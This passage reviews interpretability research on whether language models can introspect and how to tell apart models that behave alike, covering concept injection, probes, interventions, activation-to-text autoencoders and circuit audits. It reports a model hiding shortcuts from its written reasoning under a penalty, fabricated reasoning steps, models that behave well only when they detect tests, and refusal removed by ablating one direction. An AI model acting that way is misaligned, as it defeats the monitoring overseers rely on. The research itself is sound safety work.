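The timing also suggests that detecting an injection and naming the concept are different processes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the pattern just before Qwen's reply began, Qwen detected injections almost as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a middle or late layer. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared after about 43 words on average for one of the layers. Continued injection therefore seems to push the model towards the right word after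 it has reported that something is unusual.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up an explanation of what it was.

Some of their other results make the detections look less impressive. When the injection was at one particular layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain all of its detections. But for many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself, so its reports about itself for those layers are weak evidence of introspection.

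The prompt can also greatly affect detection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a smaller Qwen model a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations. The model detected 39.9% of injections, with false alarms in only 0.8% of control trials, a likelihood ratio of about 50. Without this information, it detected almost none.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that, after an injection ended, the model's stored activations still contained information that helped it pick the concept from a list. Models may therefore have more access to the concept than the "apple" guesses suggest. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have lasting effects on a model's choice of words even if the model does not recognise the injected concept.

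### How models detect injections

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, that produce a detection. They found components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" by default. Earlier layers contain many more components, called evidence carriers, that respond to unusual activations. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers tend to suppress the same gates. When they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

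To test this account, the researchers returned the gates to their usual activity while leaving the injection in place. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injection, the model still named the concept in 46% of trials, compared with 58% before the change. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms.

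Macar and colleagues also tested when this ability appears. Gemma's base model, which had only learned to predict text, did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. It reported detecting an injection in about 40% of trials of either kind.

Developers then usually train a base model to imitate good replies. They may follow this with preference training, which adjusts the weights to favour the better of two replies to the same prompt. The researchers took a version of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B that had learned only by imitation and trained it further in several ways. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a score near zero means the model's answers hardly depended on whether there was an injection.

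| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Preference training | +14.4 points |
| Preference training with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 points |
| Preference training with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

Preference training on any one subject produced the ability to some extent, and the ability survived when the researchers left any one subject out. It therefore seems to be a by-product of learning to tell better replies from worse ones. Models may still learn some accurate self-description even if ordinary training does not reward it, which may well be the case.

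Training can also hide a model's ability to detect an injection. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that when models learn to refuse requests, they also learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, a model may answer "I detect nothing" because of how it was trained to describe itself, even though its activations carry a signal of the injection.

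Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that a computer can score without a second model as judge. They marked ten positions in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which one had changed. Three smaller models located the injection in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When there was no injection, they answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these figures are probably higher than for concepts in general.

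Zou and colleagues found that small groups of attention heads influenced whether a model reported a change, and that one or two other heads helped select the position. But Macar and colleagues had found that disabling a whole layer's attention hardly affected detection. The difference between the tasks may explain the different results. To report where a change occurred, the model has to use attention to carry information from one position in the prompt to another.

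### Training a model to describe its choices

Developers are more likely to ask a model why it made a choice than whether someone has injected a thought. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini new preferences and tested whether the models could report them. The researchers used 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five features. Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings, for example.

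The models learned from 50 example choices for each character but never saw the weights. The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature, so the models could not work out the weights by looking back at their own answers.

They then trained the models on correct self-descriptions for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on new characters whose preferences they had not trained, so the models had to rely on what they had already learned about what these characters would like. The table shows the correlation between reported and actual weights.

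| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, after learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after self-description training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before self-description training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after self-description training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not seen the example choices, gave reports that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used. Common sense therefore does not explain how the trained models could report random preferences.

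Common sense is a better explanation for the results with existing preferences. A model might choose a quiet flat for a character because most people like quiet, and report a high weight for quiet for the same reason. Self-description training could then have helped it turn common sense into numbers without improving its access to its own computation.

Even the reports of random preferences need not involve introspection. Learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth could also have taught the models to state that Macbeth prefers low ceilings, without their examining how they choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

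### Telling accurate reporters apart from inside

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for internal signs of whether a model's reports come from the same source as its choices. They trained Qwen3 32B on the same kind of choices, with no training in self-description. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the target weights but at only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The two checkpoints made similar choices, but only the later one accurately reported the weights behind them.

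The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the earlier checkpoint and the other from the later one, and both learned the preferences of the same new character. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its self-reports. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same pattern.

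In the models that reported accurately, choices and self-reports both depended most on new components in layer 38. In the models that reported inaccurately, self-reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the components that produce reports to use it. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller model. Its self-reports were markedly more accurate than when they also trained later layers.

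This test is better at separating groups than at judging a single model, because the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, about 59% of accurate reporters but only 2% of inaccurate ones would score above 0.28, so such a score would be strong evidence that a model's reports are accurate. But about 16% of accurate reporters would score below 0.08, so a low score would not prove that a model's reports are inaccurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of the accurate reporters with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are true but not grounded in the process that produced their choices.

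Their method can compare the sources of a choice and a report without anyone understanding the report. But they tested it only on simple preferences with five weights, where they could check the answers. It may not work as well for the complicated decisions that people most want to ask about.

### Asking a model for a number

Some researchers ask models to rate their own states on a numerical scale, much as psychologists ask people to rate their mental images. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what these ratings measure in eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights. In 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, they asked it after every turn to rate, from 0 to 9, states such as how happy or interested it was. They left the rating questions and the model's answers to them out of the conversation, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones.

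The researchers compared the ratings with probes, which measure a model's activations along a direction associated with a state. They found the direction for the happiness probe by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to act happy with its activations when it was instructed to act sad. A probe may measure the emotion a model expresses rather than a state that exists independently of the conversation, but the ratings can still be checked against it.

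A useful rating should match the model's state before the question, but the ratings hardly did. Even where the two had a clear positive relation, the probe reading from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings on average. A reading from just after the question, as the model began its answer, explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for happiness, interest and focus fell on average while the corresponding ratings rose.

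Asking the model how happy it was changed its activations enough to move the probe readings by about three standard deviations, and so did asking how long its last reply had been. A researcher who measures a state only after asking about it may therefore find that the model's rating matches the measurement, yet learn little about the state before the question.

The ratings had some causal connection to the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi changed the activations along the direction for a state, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations. Random matching would give about eight. A model's ratings of itself were also related to its ratings of the user. Larger models' ratings did not match the right state more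 closely, although Martorell and Bianchi did not test models as large as the ones most people use.

People's ratings of their mental images are hard to compare because people have no shared standard for the numbers. Ratings from language models have this problem too, and a single rating may also reflect several of the model's states at once, including some that the question helped to create.

### Written reasoning as a report

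Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text seems to describe how the model reaches its answer, but it can also help produce that answer. A model uses the words it has already written to produce the next ones, much as a person may work out a sum on paper. The text can help in this way and still leave out much of what went on inside the model.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem. Its written reasoning was faithful, and its activations represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. People's usual description of this calculation also fit what the model did, unlike the description of addition as carrying the 1.

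When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, though researchers found no evidence that it had. When they also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to it. A reader who saw only the text could mistake these steps for an ordinary calculation.

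Training can make written reasoning less informative by rewarding a model for leaving things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. A model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Judging the model by its written reasoning alone would have overstated how much its behaviour had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

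## Methods for telling apart models that behave alike

A model's answers and its explanations of them may not show how it computes. Other methods for comparing two models differ mainly in how much access they need. Anyone who can send the models questions can compare them using carefully chosen ones. Researchers who have the weights can also record activations, change them, and train other networks to interpret them.

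### Questions on which strategies disagree

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed his ability. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's explanation that Hans was following small cues in the questioner's posture, so he failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

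If the questioner knows the answer, a horse that calculates and a horse that watches people will both tap correctly, so correct taps are hardly evidence of calculation. Pfungst's test worked because the two horses would behave differently when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Researchers can list the strategies the models might be using, find inputs for which those strategies give different outputs, and run the models on those inputs. When McCoy and colleagues did this by swapping the people in a sentence, the accuracy of their 100 BERT models ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

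An invented example shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Suppose one model judges sentences by grammar and another by shared words, and they disagree on only one ordinary sentence in 1,000. A test of 500 ordinary sentences has only a 39% chance of including at least one that separates them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Now suppose the word-matching model gets a swapped sentence wrong 95% of the time and the grammatical model 10% of the time. One wrong answer then favours word matching by a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and two independent wrong answers favour it by about 90.

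Researchers can also disturb a model's processing and see whether its answer changes. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can edit that text without access to the model's weights. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the model often gave the same answer, which means those answers did not depend on the altered steps. Two models that normally write similar reasoning and reach the same answers could respond quite differently to these edits.

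The main weakness of behavioural tests is that someone has to think of the strategy a model might be using before they can test for it. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2019 case in which an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs contained a copyright tag. Removing the tag is an obvious test, but nobody has a reason to try it before noticing the tag.

### When no permitted test can separate two systems

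A tester who can ask only for two-digit sums and see only the answers cannot distinguish someone who adds column by column from someone who looks up each sum in a table, if both always answer correctly. Asking for a three-digit sum or timing the answers could distinguish them, but the test allows neither.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a limit on testing whether a model's hidden aims are the ones its developers intended. If every possible set of results D from a fixed set of permitted tests is as probable under one hypothesis about the model, H, as under another, H′, so that P(D | H) = P(D | H′), no rule for interpreting the results can tell which hypothesis is true. The tests can only narrow the possibilities to a group of hypotheses that all predict the same behaviour.

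This matters most when a model can pick up clues that it is being tested. One model might refuse every harmful request, while another refuses only those that look like part of a test. The two will behave identically on any test whose requests all look like test requests. The second model's pattern can arise even if the clues are imperfect and the model has no plan to deceive, for example when it has become too used to the style of test questions.

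Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find failures and measure how often a model follows the rules under stated conditions. But passing them is not good evidence about behaviour in conditions the tests do not cover, and running more tests of the same type does not change that.

### Recording activations

Researchers with access to models' activations can look for differences that don't appear in their outputs. They can train a probe, a simple program that reads one property from a network's activations, such as whether a sum involves a carry. Researchers decoded brain scans of people with aphantasia in a similar way.

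Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens, a method for reading out which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers without choosing a property to look for in advance. It averages measurements, taken at many positions in text, of how small changes in activations affect later activations. Some positions give very noisy measurements, so an improved version, J++, groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. J++ finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as an early result.

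Researchers can compare two models directly by giving both the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. One common method is to test how well weighted sums of one model's activations predict the other's, and the reverse. Swapping two units within a model does not change the result.

Two networks can have the same activations but use them differently. Suppose two networks each contain both a column-adding route and a table of sums, and all their activations match on every input. For 47 + 38, both routes reach 85 in both networks. The first network copies its output from the column-adding route, and the second copies it from the table. A probe would find the correct sum in both routes of both networks, but it could not show which route produced the answer.

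The Clock and Pizza networks are a real example of a similar problem. Their activations just after attention were nearly alike, but their scores for the right answer behaved differently.

Incomplete recordings are also less informative, and He and colleagues worked out exactly how much one missing unit can hide. They studied integrated information (φ), which measures how much a network's parts affect one another as a whole. A contested theory identifies φ with consciousness, but here it serves only as an example of a property that depends on a network's inner workings.

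In the four-unit networks studied, φ cannot exceed 1.21 bits. If researchers don't record one unit, networks whose φ differs by up to 1.13 bits can produce identical recordings of a single step. A valid 95% interval for φ must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, or 84% of the largest possible value, however many trials they run.

With two hidden units, even longer recordings may not help. In networks whose units compute whether an odd number of their inputs are on, He and colleagues proved that the recordings depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities. A unit that is right with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1. Hidden units that are right 90% and 70% of the time have fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4, while units that are right 82% and 75% of the time have fidelities of 0.64 and 0.5. Both pairs have a product of 0.32, so if everything else is the same, no amount of recording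 from the other units would show which pair was there. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen value, even once, removes the ambiguity.

### Exchanging part of the internal state

An intervention can tell apart the two networks that each contain a column-adding route and a table. If an experimenter changes the table route's result from 85 to 86, the network that copies from the table will answer 86, and the other will still answer 85.

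Researchers often copy the new value from a run on another input, as He and colleagues did when they counted attention heads, so that the network receives a state it could have produced itself. For a network that may be adding in columns, this interchange intervention would take three runs:

1. The network adds 47 and 38 and answers 85. The researchers save its activations.
2. The same network adds 41 and 38, which involves no carry, and answers 79. The researchers save these activations too.
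3. The network adds 47 and 38 again, but the researchers replace the activations that seem to represent the carry with those from the second run.

If those activations represent the carry, the network should now answer 75, like a person who forgets to carry. A network that looks up the whole sum in a table has no separate carry to swap, so this intervention should not make it answer 75. The test can therefore tell apart two strategies that give the same answer to every ordinary question.

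Šekrst and Geld use an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku as their example of a good test. Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first activated something representing Texas and then produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement would probably not have produced California's capital if the original activity had not represented Texas.

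Interventions can still mislead. The researchers found the Texas activity using a substitute network, trained to imitate the original model but easier to interpret. They measured the effect on the original model's answer, so the test did not rely wholly on the substitute. But the substitute defined the parts they manipulated, and those might not match the original's own parts.

Disabling a redundant connection may have no effect even though the network normally uses it. Results can also depend on whether researchers replace activations with zeros, averages, or values from another input.

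A circuit's test results can depend heavily on whether researchers keep individual connections or whole attention heads. A circuit search may select only one of the ten connections that leave a head. A strict test keeps only that connection, while a looser and more common test keeps all ten. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test could make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than the strict one. Two circuits can both pass the looser test because of connections that belong to neither.

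A strict test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs. Circuits for common and rare words were interchangeable under this test. A second task, matching verbs to their subjects, gave a similar result.

### Comparing two models without interpreting either

Researchers usually work out how each model does a task before they compare the two. This is slow, and in small networks several circuits or descriptions of the same network can pass the usual tests. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) present an algorithm that estimates whether two models use the same method without identifying that method.

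Their starting point is that if two methods are the same, any network that carries out one also carries out the other. So if models A and B share a method, altered versions of A that keep its method should be no more similar to one another than they are to altered versions of B. The algorithm checks this in repeated rounds:

1. It makes two variants of each model by changing parts that do not affect how the model does the task.
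2. It asks whether one variant of A has activations at least as similar to those of A's other variant as to those of a variant of B.
3. It asks the same question with A and B exchanged.
4. It counts the "yes" answers over all rounds.

For n rounds and s "yes" answers, the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|. With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If a model's variants are closer to each other in half of them, s/n is 1 and the score is 1, meaning that the activations do not separate the models. If they are closer in 150, s/n is 1.5 and the score is 0.5, and if they are closer in all 200, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

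The variants make this more informative than comparing the two original models. The two networks with both a column-adding route and a table have identical activations in their original form, but the first network's variants would keep the column-adding route and could scramble the table, while the second network's variants would do the reverse. The route that stayed unchanged across each set would be the one that mattered in that network.

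Sun and Toneva first tried the algorithm on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sort the list and check the result and two that detect duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, with different designs and weights. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time.

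They then applied the algorithm to GPT-2 and Pythia models completing sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. Earlier researchers had concluded that models within each family share a circuit for this task but that the two families use different circuits.

| Comparison | Average congruity |
|---|---|
| Within the group of sorting procedures | 0.43 |
| Sorting procedures with counting procedures | 0.01 |
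| Within each of the two language model families | 0.73 and 0.92 |
| GPT-2 models with Pythia models | 0.13 |

A useful measure should give a low score between sorting and counting, as this one does. The intermediate score of 0.43 between sorting from low to high and sorting from high to low is harder to interpret, because the two procedures are the same at one level of detail and different at another. The algorithm measures how similar two methods are, but researchers still have to decide how similar they must be to count as the same method.

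Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights were congruent on this task. If the scores are reliable, researchers could save work by studying the smaller model to learn how the larger one performs the task. But the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights also scored unexpectedly high against some GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The low average score between families does not rule out a shared step within the calculation, such as the common operation that Schiffman found for this task.

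The algorithm also depends on knowing which parts of a model can change without affecting its method. For the language models, Sun and Toneva identified these parts from published circuits. If a circuit search missed a connection that matters, the parts treated as unimportant will include it, and the variants may no longer use the original method.

### Looking for what changed between two checkpoints

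Model diffing compares closely related models, such as checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. Researchers look for internal features present in one model but not the other.

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of patterns. A penalty limits how many patterns it uses at once, so it rebuilds each activation from only a few, and many of the patterns match recognisable ideas. For model diffing, researchers can train a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary from the earlier and later checkpoints together. Each entry has a version for each checkpoint. If an entry is strong in the later checkpoint and absent from the earlier one, training may have added that feature.

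The penalty can also create false differences. In a simplified example, a feature has a strength of 1 in the later checkpoint and 0.3 in the earlier one. The dictionary records each strength x as a value w, and training minimizes (x − w)² + 0.8w, where the last term is the penalty. The best value for the later checkpoint is 0.6. For the earlier one, recording the true strength would add a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while leaving the feature out adds an error of only 0.3² = 0.09. The dictionary therefore records 0.6 and 0, and the feature looks new although the earlier checkpoint already had it.

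Training can also split one shared idea into two entries, one for each checkpoint. To rule out both problems, researchers can use a probe to search the earlier checkpoint for the supposedly new feature, or add the feature to that checkpoint's activations and see whether its behaviour changes in the same way.

The names people give to features can also be wrong. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, then check whether the name predicts when it is active. Šekrst and Geld point out that a name can pass this check even if it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside the feature's real role.

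### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two adapted copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

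Training rewards the verbaliser when the activation rebuilt from its description is close to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that this goal is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Researchers therefore cannot check a description against the truth, but they can measure whether it allows an accurate reconstruction.

This goal doesn't require readable English, so the verbaliser and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the developers first train both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

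Šekrst and Geld report that the descriptions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations for three Claude models. On this scale, 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation. Each NLA also read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Two models could therefore have the same descriptions but differ in another layer or in activation information that the descriptions leave out.

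NLAs have nevertheless helped researchers find real problems. Some early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English-speaking users in the wrong language, and NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English speaker as Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

In another case, the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

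### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can let the reconstructor identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good without the second part, and could be just as good if that part were false, for example if it described the model as estimating the reader's social class.

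They argue from what the training goal rewards and did no new experiment, but the original developers' tests give the argument some support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated one, so related false claims can also help the reconstructor. The trends were noisy, and the test did not cover claims about the model's own thinking, which matter most here.

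*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed the same kind of method. Chalnev's descriptions made it possible to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the describing model did. A description can therefore be distinctive enough to usually identify its activation and still omit, or get wrong, something the activation clearly contains.

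Changing what training rewards may reduce the number of false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that an ordinary reconstructor gives one best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits an activation of 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or +2 equally often for the rest. For both descriptions, the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so training doesn't favor either description. Their version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it slowed the growth of unsupported claims without making the descriptions less useful.

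An intervention can independently check an NLA's claim, as with the rhyme, but may not confirm its wording. For example, NLA descriptions sometimes suggest that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and directly changed the related activations, and the measured signs of this belief rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only "this prompt looks artificial" would rise and fall in the same way.

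NLAs can again describe different computations in the same words. The verbalisers start as language models and learn their style of description from summaries that a language model wrote. Two verbalisers may both write "working out the sum" even though one model adds in columns and the other uses a table. Matching descriptions are therefore weak evidence that two models compute in the same way, but a difference is a good reason to look further, preferably with an intervention.

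Interest in these tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

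### How much evidence an experiment can give

He and colleagues offer a way to calculate, before running an experiment, whether it could settle a claim about how a network computes. Their measure is based on the likelihood ratio. Because the ratios from independent trials multiply, their logarithms add, and the evidence can be averaged per trial. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Take a claim that is true of some network, and consider every possible network of which it is false. For each of these rivals, one can work out how much evidence against it an average trial would provide. The information distance, D*, is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. As a formula,

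D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ].

Here θ′ is a rival network and wₐ is the share of trials that use experiment a. Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of that experiment's results for the true network and the rival. KL is the average log of the likelihood ratio between them when the claim is true.

If D* is zero, no amount of data from those experiments can establish the claim. If D* is greater than zero, a method that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α) / D* trials on average, where α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, this minimum is about 3.0 / D* trials.

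The chain of copying units and the recurrent network of odd-or-even units described earlier produce the same outputs, but φ is 0 for the chain and 0.28 bits for the recurrent network. He and colleagues calculated the average number of trials needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network, assuming that it is the true one and that both were equally likely at the start.

| What the experimenter records | Evidence per trial | Trials to reach 20:1 |
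|---|---|---|
| Input and output only | 0 | No number is enough |
| One inner unit | About 0.18 nats | About 17 |
| All four units | About 0.75 nats | About 4 |

The middle column is calculated from the last one. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, which over 17 recordings of the inner unit is about 0.18 nats per recording. Each recording therefore multiplies the odds by about e^0.18 ≈ 1.2 on average. Trials that record only input and output leave the odds unchanged.

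One step after the start, the second unit of the chain matches the input bit 69.7% of the time. The second unit of the recurrent network correctly reflects the other three units 80% of the time. In half of the starting states, both rules give the second unit the same value, so recording it reveals little. Most of the evidence comes from the other half, where the rules give opposite values.

The calculation also assumes that a recording is wrong 10% of the time. With this error, in the half of starting states where the rules disagree, the recorded value differs from the input bit in 74% of trials for the recurrent network and 34% for the chain. A recorded value that differs from the input bit therefore favours the recurrent network by a likelihood ratio of 0.74 / 0.34, or about 2.2. An experimenter who used only these starting states would gain about 0.33 nats per trial and need about nine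 trials instead of 17. Choosing the starting state is like choosing the swapped sentences for BERT, except that the difference appears inside the network.

### Auditing seven language models

Claims about circuits in language models usually include a threshold, such as "some set of at most three heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time". He et al. show that the work needed to establish such a claim depends on how far the best set is above the threshold. Near the threshold, halving the gap requires about four times as much work.

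In the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2's best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, half a percentage point above the threshold. By the formula, establishing that they pass with a 5% risk of error takes at least about 20,000 interventions. The best pair in the model trained from seed 21 succeeded 96.3% of the time, and establishing that it passes takes at least about 100. In practice, the method He and colleagues used required between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of interventions.

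Researchers more often try every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and report whether any of them passes. Among many candidates, one is likely to score above its true performance by luck. When the best set was really half a percentage point below the threshold, this approach gave a false pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. The stricter method gave no false passes in 3,600 audits of language models.

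The researchers then audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. Each model did one or more of three tasks: completing sentences about two people, naming capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, the researchers recorded the claim they would test and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted range for 89% of these claims, compared with the 80% they had expected.

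Showing that no smaller set of heads would suffice takes many more interventions than showing that one set does. One successful pair proves that two heads are enough, but proving that no pair is enough means ruling out every pair in the model. That took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, compared with about 1,000 to rule out every head individually. The researchers determined the exact number of heads needed in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. These guarantees cover only the number of heads, not how a model reaches its answer.

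The researchers also audited how models refuse harmful requests. Five of the models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 such requests. In each, removing a single direction from the activations reduced refusals to at most 1.4%. The researchers needed no more than 200 interventions to establish that such a direction existed. Adding such a direction made the same models refuse between 94.5% and 99.8% of harmless requests. The researchers could not have learned from the models' ordinary refusal rates that refusal depended on one direction.
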